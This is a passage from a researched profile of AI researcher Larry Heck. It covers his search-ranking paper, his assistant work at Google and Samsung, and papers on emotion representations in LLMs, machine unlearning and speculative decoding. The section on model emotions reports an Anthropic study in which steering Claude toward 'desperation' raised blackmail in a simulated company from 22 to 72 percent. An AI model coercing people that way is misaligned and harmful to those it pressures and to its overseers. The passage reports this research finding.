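where the sum covers all five pages and γ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose γ is 10, the clicked page has a similarity of 0.8 and the other four have 0.5. The clicked page then gets a probability of 0.83, and raising its similarity to 0.9 would increase that to 0.93. Training adjusted the weights to make the clicked pages as probable as possible, using about 100 million pairs of queries and titles.

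The team tested the model on 16,510 queries, each with about 15 pages that people had rated for relevance from 0 to 4. The pages were new or rarely visited, so the models had to rank them by title alone, without click records. The main measure, NDCG@1, compares the relevance of the top-ranked page with that of the best available page, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Trained on clicks | NDCG@1 |
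|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | No | 0.319 |
| Earlier deep network | No | 0.310 |
| Best earlier model in the comparison | Yes | 0.337 |
| Deep network without letter groups | Yes | 0.342 |
| Single-layer model with letter groups | Yes | 0.357 |
| Full model | Yes | 0.362 |

The full model beat keyword matching on 1,985 queries and lost to it on 1,077. In one of its successes, it matched the query "ccra" to the title "canada revenue agency website", though the two share no words.

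Training on clicks improved the score much more than adding layers did. When the researchers trained the earlier deep network's design on clicks, its score rose from 0.310 to 0.342. Adding layers to a single-layer model with letter groups raised the score only from 0.357 to 0.362, though that difference was statistically significant.

Georgia Tech (2024) credits the paper with one of the most successful innovations in Microsoft's Bing search engine. That may be true, but Huang and colleagues report only offline tests, using records from an unnamed commercial search engine. Georgia Tech also describes the paper as the first to distinguish good clicks from bad ones when training a search model. The published method instead treats every clicked page as at least partly relevant and contrasts it with pages nobody clicked, as did one of the earlier models it was compared with.

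The paper received the Test of Time Award from the Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), probably at the October 2024 conference, since Georgia Tech reported the award as recent news that December. Some accounts date it to 2020, but a paper must be at least ten years old to qualify, according to *2023 ACM CIKM Test of Time Award* (Ferragina, 2023), so one from 2013 could not have won before 2023. Ferragina's own paper won that year. Po-Sen Huang of the University of Illinois was the first of the six listed authors and Heck was the last, although Georgia Tech's article calls the work "his 2013 paper".

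### Google and Samsung

Heck had moved to Google by the time the slot-filling paper appeared. He founded a research group there called Deep Dialogue, which applied deep learning to conversation. According to Voicebot's *Larry Heck CEO of Viv Labs and SVP at Samsung Talks Bixby* (2019), Google incorporated the group's work into Google Assistant. The Georgia Research Alliance calls Deep Dialogue "a research effort behind" the assistant. Neither source names a feature that came from the group or measures its effect. They support the claim that he contributed research to Google Assistant, but not that he had a founding role like the one he had with Cortana.

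Heck joined Samsung in 2017 to lead research and, according to the Georgia Research Alliance, created AI centers in Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. He headed the Silicon Valley center before moving to Bixby. In 2019 he became chief executive of Viv Labs, a Samsung subsidiary that Cheyer had co-founded, and took charge of Bixby in North America. Biographies that list him as chief executive of Viv Labs from 2017 to 2021 include the time he spent in his earlier research job. Voicebot wrote in 2019 that he oversaw "all things Bixby", but Heck's own description of the job is limited to North America.

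Samsung tried to broaden Bixby by letting outside developers add services to it. A developer wrote an add-on, called a capsule, that described the information a service used and the actions it could perform. Bixby then selected which actions to run for each request. Samsung offered $125,000 in prizes in a 2019 contest to attract developers. Bixby was on 160 million devices by then, though that number does not show how many people used it.

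Some accounts credit Heck with one of the first large deployments of transformer language models, in a feature called Bixby Categories that Samsung launched at its 2019 developer conference. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a passage by calculating how strongly each piece of text should influence the others. The accounts do not give the model's name or size, or the number of people who used it. Heck's website biography lists other firsts but not this one, and Voicebot's profile, published shortly after the conference, does not mention it either. The deployment may well have happened, but there is too little evidence to rank it among the first.

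Heck's connection to Amazon's Alexa is much weaker than his connection to the other assistants. He was a technical adviser to Yap, a speech recognition company that Amazon bought. The Georgia Research Alliance says Amazon bought Yap to start Alexa, and Voicebot describes Yap's technology as the basis of Alexa's speech recognition. Even if both are right, this links Heck to Alexa only through his advisory role at Yap.

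## What has he researched and argued for since returning to Georgia Tech?

Heck started at Georgia Tech on August 15, 2021. In the 2024 interview with Georgia Tech, he said he had wanted to give back to the university and its students, and saw ways to contribute, particularly in AI. According to the Georgia Research Alliance, he had been on the advisory board of the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering since 2013 and was chairing it when the university appointed him.

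He holds the Rhesa S. Farmer chair in advanced computing concepts, is an Eminent Scholar of the Georgia Research Alliance, and heads the AI Virtual Assistant (AVA) Lab. His other titles are harder to establish because old ones remain online. In 2023 Georgia Tech formed its AI Hub, a network for AI research across the campus. Irfan Essa and Heck, whom the university described as "interim co-director", led it at first, and Pascal Van Hentenryck later became director. The hub is now called Tech AI (Georgia Tech, 2026), and its staff page lists Heck as a professor with no leadership post. Georgia Tech's *Larry Heck*, a profile on its Machine Learning Center's website, still lists him as co-director of the AI Hub, which is out of date. In a notice about his 2024 inventors' fellowship, Georgia Tech called him executive director of the Machine Learning Center. The center's profile does not mention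 that post, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

Heck said in 2024 that the hub would support AI projects too large for small groups of professors. He also wanted the university to use its own technology. Arriving students would get a personal assistant that would help them choose courses and tutor them until they graduated. His lab was already running its assistant, AVA, on a large screen in its open space so people could talk to it as they walked past.

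### An assistant that reads voices and faces

In a 2026 interview with the Georgia Research Alliance, Heck said his goal was a digital avatar that could hold a full conversation and interpret tone of voice, facial expressions and hand gestures as well as words. A transcript leaves out these vocal and visual cues, so it may not show whether "Fine, go ahead" is permission or a complaint.

Heck said the problem had turned out to be very hard, partly because there are few good recordings of face-to-face conversation to learn from. His team is starting to collect video and audio and label what people do in them. But he does not think more data will be enough for emotion, because there are too many combinations. Ten emotions, ten tones of voice, ten facial expressions and ten gestures would give 10,000 combinations, before counting the words. He therefore looks for structure that language models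 have already learned from text.

### How language models represent emotion

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) looked for the part of these lists that represents emotion.

They began with neutral sentences that a program had rewritten in several emotional tones, so that emotion was the main systematic difference between the versions. For each sentence they averaged the hidden states of its tokens, then subtracted the average over all sentences. If X is the resulting table, with one row per sentence, singular value decomposition splits it into

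X = ASVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the space of hidden states, and S shows how much the sentences vary along each. The first few directions capture the largest differences, which here should be emotional. In his thesis, Heck also reduced many measurements of machine vibrations to a few useful directions.

The first direction ran from anger and fear to happiness and excitement, so the team interpreted it as pleasantness. Also going by the emotions at each end, they linked the next three to control, to the urge to approach or avoid something, and possibly to arousal. The order of the emotions was stable from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1, the average rank correlations for the first three directions were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order.

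The team found that each emotion was spread across many units rather than held in a single place. On average, 75 percent of the units in a layer could distinguish a given basic emotion from the others with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share was 98 percent for sadness and 48 percent for fear.

They then tested whether the directions also fit text written by people. They used eight collections, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The collections cover six languages counting English, though the abstract gives the number as five. The models were Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

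The average direction for each emotion was similar in real and rewritten text, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. The distances between emotions matched less well. In the version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, about half the layers were badly distorted. Simple classifiers using the directions picked the right emotion only 39 to 47 percent of the time, though this was above chance. The abstract's phrase "universal emotional subspace" is therefore too strong. The team says its claims are about the broad directions, which the models do share, but the detailed arrangement varies.

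### Changing the emotion a model perceives

The team also built a module that changes which emotion a model perceives in a text. At selected layers it replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + U g(Uᵀh)

Here U holds 40 of the emotion directions, and g is a small neural network trained separately for each target emotion. The change stays within those 40 directions. Training rewards the module when the model names the target emotion, and penalizes it for altering the model's final hidden state:

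L = (1 − cos(h, h′)) + γ‖h − h′‖ / (‖h‖ + ‖h′‖)

In this formula, h is the final hidden state without the module, h′ is the final hidden state with it, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The penalty is zero if nothing changes. The table shows how often each model named the target emotion before and after steering, averaged over nine emotions.

| Model | Texts | Before | After | Average penalty |
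|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | English | 9% | 83% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | Other languages | 8% | 84% | 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 | English | 11% | 91% | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | Other languages | 11% | 86% | 0.06 |
| Ministral | English | 10% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Ministral | Other languages | 11% | 79% | 0.09 |

The module clearly works, but not all the results support the abstract's claim of "especially strong control for basic emotions." With Llama on English text, it reached 58 percent for anger and 68 percent for fear, both basic emotions, but 92 percent for envy and 90 percent for excitement.

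A low penalty also does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. In one of the paper's examples, a person waiting in a long line does not feel impatient, but in the angry version the same person is trying to contain their frustration. The person's feeling is part of the text's meaning, so the example does not fit the Georgia Research Alliance's statement that the module changes how a model perceives a text "without changing its meaning".

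Reichman and colleagues recommend the method for uses that people know about and control, such as adjusting the tone of their own writing. They say it is not meant for covert persuasion.

### Do these models have emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that representing emotions is not the same as having them. They are responding to a study in which the AI company Anthropic found representations of 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the model has "functional emotions". They do not discuss Heck's paper.

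In their view, emotions interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganize how the person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats. Brain activity during the same emotion also varies between people and occasions. A fear direction that is always the same therefore looks to them more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like being afraid.

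The disagreement is largely about whether changes in behavior are enough. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened Claude's "desperate" representation and suppressed its "calm" one, the rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22 to 72 percent. Goldenberg and Gross reply that any information in the context can change what a model writes, and they would want to see a lasting change in how the model processes information.

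Heck's paper mostly avoids this dispute. It claims that models represent emotion in an organized way and that a module can change how they classify a text, but not that they feel anything. Some of its wording, such as "internal affective state", suggests more than the experiments test. The paper reports consistent results across languages and types of writing, which one would also expect if the models had learned emotional concepts.

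*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats part of Anthropic's analysis on Google's Gemma 2 and gives some independent support for the pleasantness direction. The first direction correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. The correlation was already 0.48 in the model's initial word representations, before any layer had processed the context, so much of the pattern seems to come from the meanings of individual words.

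### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from the start. Retraining is the most reliable way to remove the information, but it often takes too much computing. Training Llama 2 70B, for example, took about 1.7 million hours of processor time.

Heck and Tyler Lizzo, a member of his lab, have worked on a more efficient way to remove knowledge from large language models. In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2024) presented the method mainly as a way to comply with privacy laws. In the final version, Lizzo and Heck (2025) instead emphasized making models more efficient. For example, a model that can use a calculator may not need to do arithmetic itself, so removing that skill could make better use of its weights.

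The method first trains a compact set of weights, T, on the task to be removed, one layer at a time. Subtracting T from the model would remove the task but also damage related ones that use the same directions. The second step therefore takes each direction v in T and removes whatever it shares with the directions u₁, …, u_N of a task the model should keep:

v′ = v − Σ [(v · uⱼ) / (uⱼ · uⱼ)] uⱼ

If v is (3, 4) and the task to keep uses the direction (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 4). The third step subtracts a mixture of T and its cleaned version T′ from the model's weights W:

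W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

A larger α protects the related task more but removes less of the target. In the main experiment, Lizzo and Heck tried to remove Llama 2 70B's ability to solve school math word problems while keeping its arithmetic. These are its scores out of 1:

| Version | Word problems (remove) | Arithmetic (keep) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.991 |
| α = 0 | 0.017 | 0.633 |
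| α = 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.878 |
| α = 1 | 0.087 | 0.956 |
| Knowledge Unlearning, a rival method | 0.043 | 0.487 |

With α at 0.75, the method removed about as much as the rival method and did much less damage to arithmetic. It failed in the reverse case, when the target was arithmetic and word problems were protected. Arithmetic stayed at 0.825, so the method had removed little of that skill. Lizzo and Heck concluded that the two skills overlap completely, which is plausible because solving a word problem requires arithmetic.

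A newer version edits only the layers where T is largest and finds the directions faster. Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *QR-Erase* that this version cut Llama 3 70B's arithmetic score from 0.995 to 0.203, while its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell only from 0.505 to 0.481. It is hard to see how a model that had lost most of its arithmetic could still solve nearly as many of those problems, so the edit may have disrupted how the model answers the arithmetic test more than its ability to calculate.

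They also used a stricter test, in which a model has to forget invented facts. A statistical test compares its answers with those of a model that never learned them, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as success. The new method achieved a p-value of 0.279, and the model's general usefulness fell only from 0.623 to 0.612. Removing the facts in English also removed them in Spanish, Italian and Hindi by this standard, but usefulness in Hindi fell from 0.529 to 0.439.

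The same paper also covers speaker recognition, Heck's old subject. Lizzo and Heck trained Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles both speech and text, to identify speakers, then made it forget some of them. Before the forgetting, the right speaker was among the model's top five guesses for 87.1 percent of recordings of the speakers to be forgotten; afterward, the figure was 16.4 percent. For the speakers it was meant to remember, the figure fell from 87.4 to 83.3 percent.

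When they removed randomly chosen recordings instead of whole speakers, accuracy on those recordings fell from 94.4 to 15.7 percent. They count this as strong forgetting, but the drop may be too large. A model trained on other recordings of the same people, but not on these, would probably still recognize most of the voices. An unusually low score could even reveal which recordings someone had asked to remove.

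A model that stops giving an answer may still contain the information. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard test that reliably distinguishes suppressed answers from real forgetting, and says hostile prompts or further training can often undo the effects of existing methods. In *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Lizzo and Heck list resistance to such relearning as an open problem. This matters most for privacy, because someone seeking personal data may try many prompts.

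It is unclear whether Heck has a patent on this work. According to the Georgia Research Alliance's profile, he "filed a U.S. patent", which would mean he applied for one, but in the 2026 interview Heck said his group had "received a patent". Neither page gives a patent number, so it is safer to say that he has applied.

### Faster answers and smaller models

Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance that sending every request to a distant data center slows conversation. He wants more of the work to happen on the user's device, which would also save companies money and improve privacy. He argues that this is becoming practical because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the leading companies' models on tasks such as coding. The strongest open models are still generally too large for a phone, so his lab removes parts of LLMs to make smaller models and combines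 several of the smaller models.

A model on a small device also has to produce text quickly. An LLM normally generates one token at a time, running all its layers for each. In speculative decoding, a faster drafter guesses several tokens and the full model checks them together. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting starts at" and the drafter guesses "nine", "on", "Monday", "morning". If the full model would have written "nine on Tuesday", it accepts the first two guesses, replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday" and discards the rest. That one check produces three tokens, the same three the full model would have written alone.

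The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each of four guesses has an independent chance a of being accepted, given that the ones before it were, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

This is about 3.4 if a is 0.8 but only 1.6 if a is 0.4, and the time spent drafting reduces the benefit further.

In *Draft, Verify, and Improve*, Bhansali and Heck (2025) describe a drafter that keeps learning while the model is in use. They used the first two of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers as the drafter and the rest to check its guesses. The drafter first learns to imitate the full model, then learns from which guesses the full model accepts. Only the drafter's output stage changes, so the full model's answers stay the same.

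Their system made Vicuna-7B 2.16 times as fast on average over six kinds of task, compared with 2.18 times for EAGLE-2, a leading rival. EAGLE-2 was clearly faster on mathematics and multi-turn conversation, and Heck's avatar needs to be fast in conversation. The new drafter needed only 2,000 training prompts, each used once, while the original EAGLE went through 60,000 samples 40 times.

These speedups may not carry over to ordinary devices. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested speculative decoding on consumer hardware and found that a separate drafter sometimes took longer per token than the compressed model it was supposed to speed up. Heck's design should be less prone to this because its drafter is only two layers of the same model. But the paper also found that on one setup for Apple hardware, checking several tokens together took longer with every token added, which removes most of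 the advantage of any drafter.

### His public views on AI

Heck told Georgia Tech in 2024 that he saw AI as a collaborator that "augments and elevates humanity" rather than displacing people. In 2026 he called this "augmented human intelligence" and compared it to Iron Man's suit. He imagines AI researchers solving problems faster with an assistant that responds so smoothly that they hardly notice the interface. He wants to build such an assistant, which explains his interest in delay and tone of voice, but neither interview includes evidence about how employers will use such assistants or whether they will need fewer people as a result.

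In 2024 he also said that generative AI was "not a sudden breakthrough" and came from decades of slow, steady work. His career supports this, since he was training neural networks on speech in the 1990s. But AI's abilities and their effects could still change quickly at times, despite the long history of research.

In 2014 Heck predicted that assistants would expand from calendars and reminders to almost any task. In 2026 he expected the next three to five years, until about 2029 to 2031, to go into building the foundation of a "conversational operating system" that would make this possible. The first uses he is considering are tutoring and help with AI research. He also said unlearning could reduce harmful or biased answers and help models comply with privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

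AI-CARING's undated profile *Larry Heck* comes closest to stating a position on reliability. The profile, from a research institute that develops AI to support older adults, says language models can make mistakes on tasks that require high precision, such as legal, medical or tax advice, and can miss common sense or the user's immediate situation. Heck's lab tries to reduce these errors by giving the assistant more context, such as the document or image the user is looking at.

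Heck has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI. He has said that unlearning can help companies meet privacy rules, but has not publicly said what rules he thinks governments should adopt.
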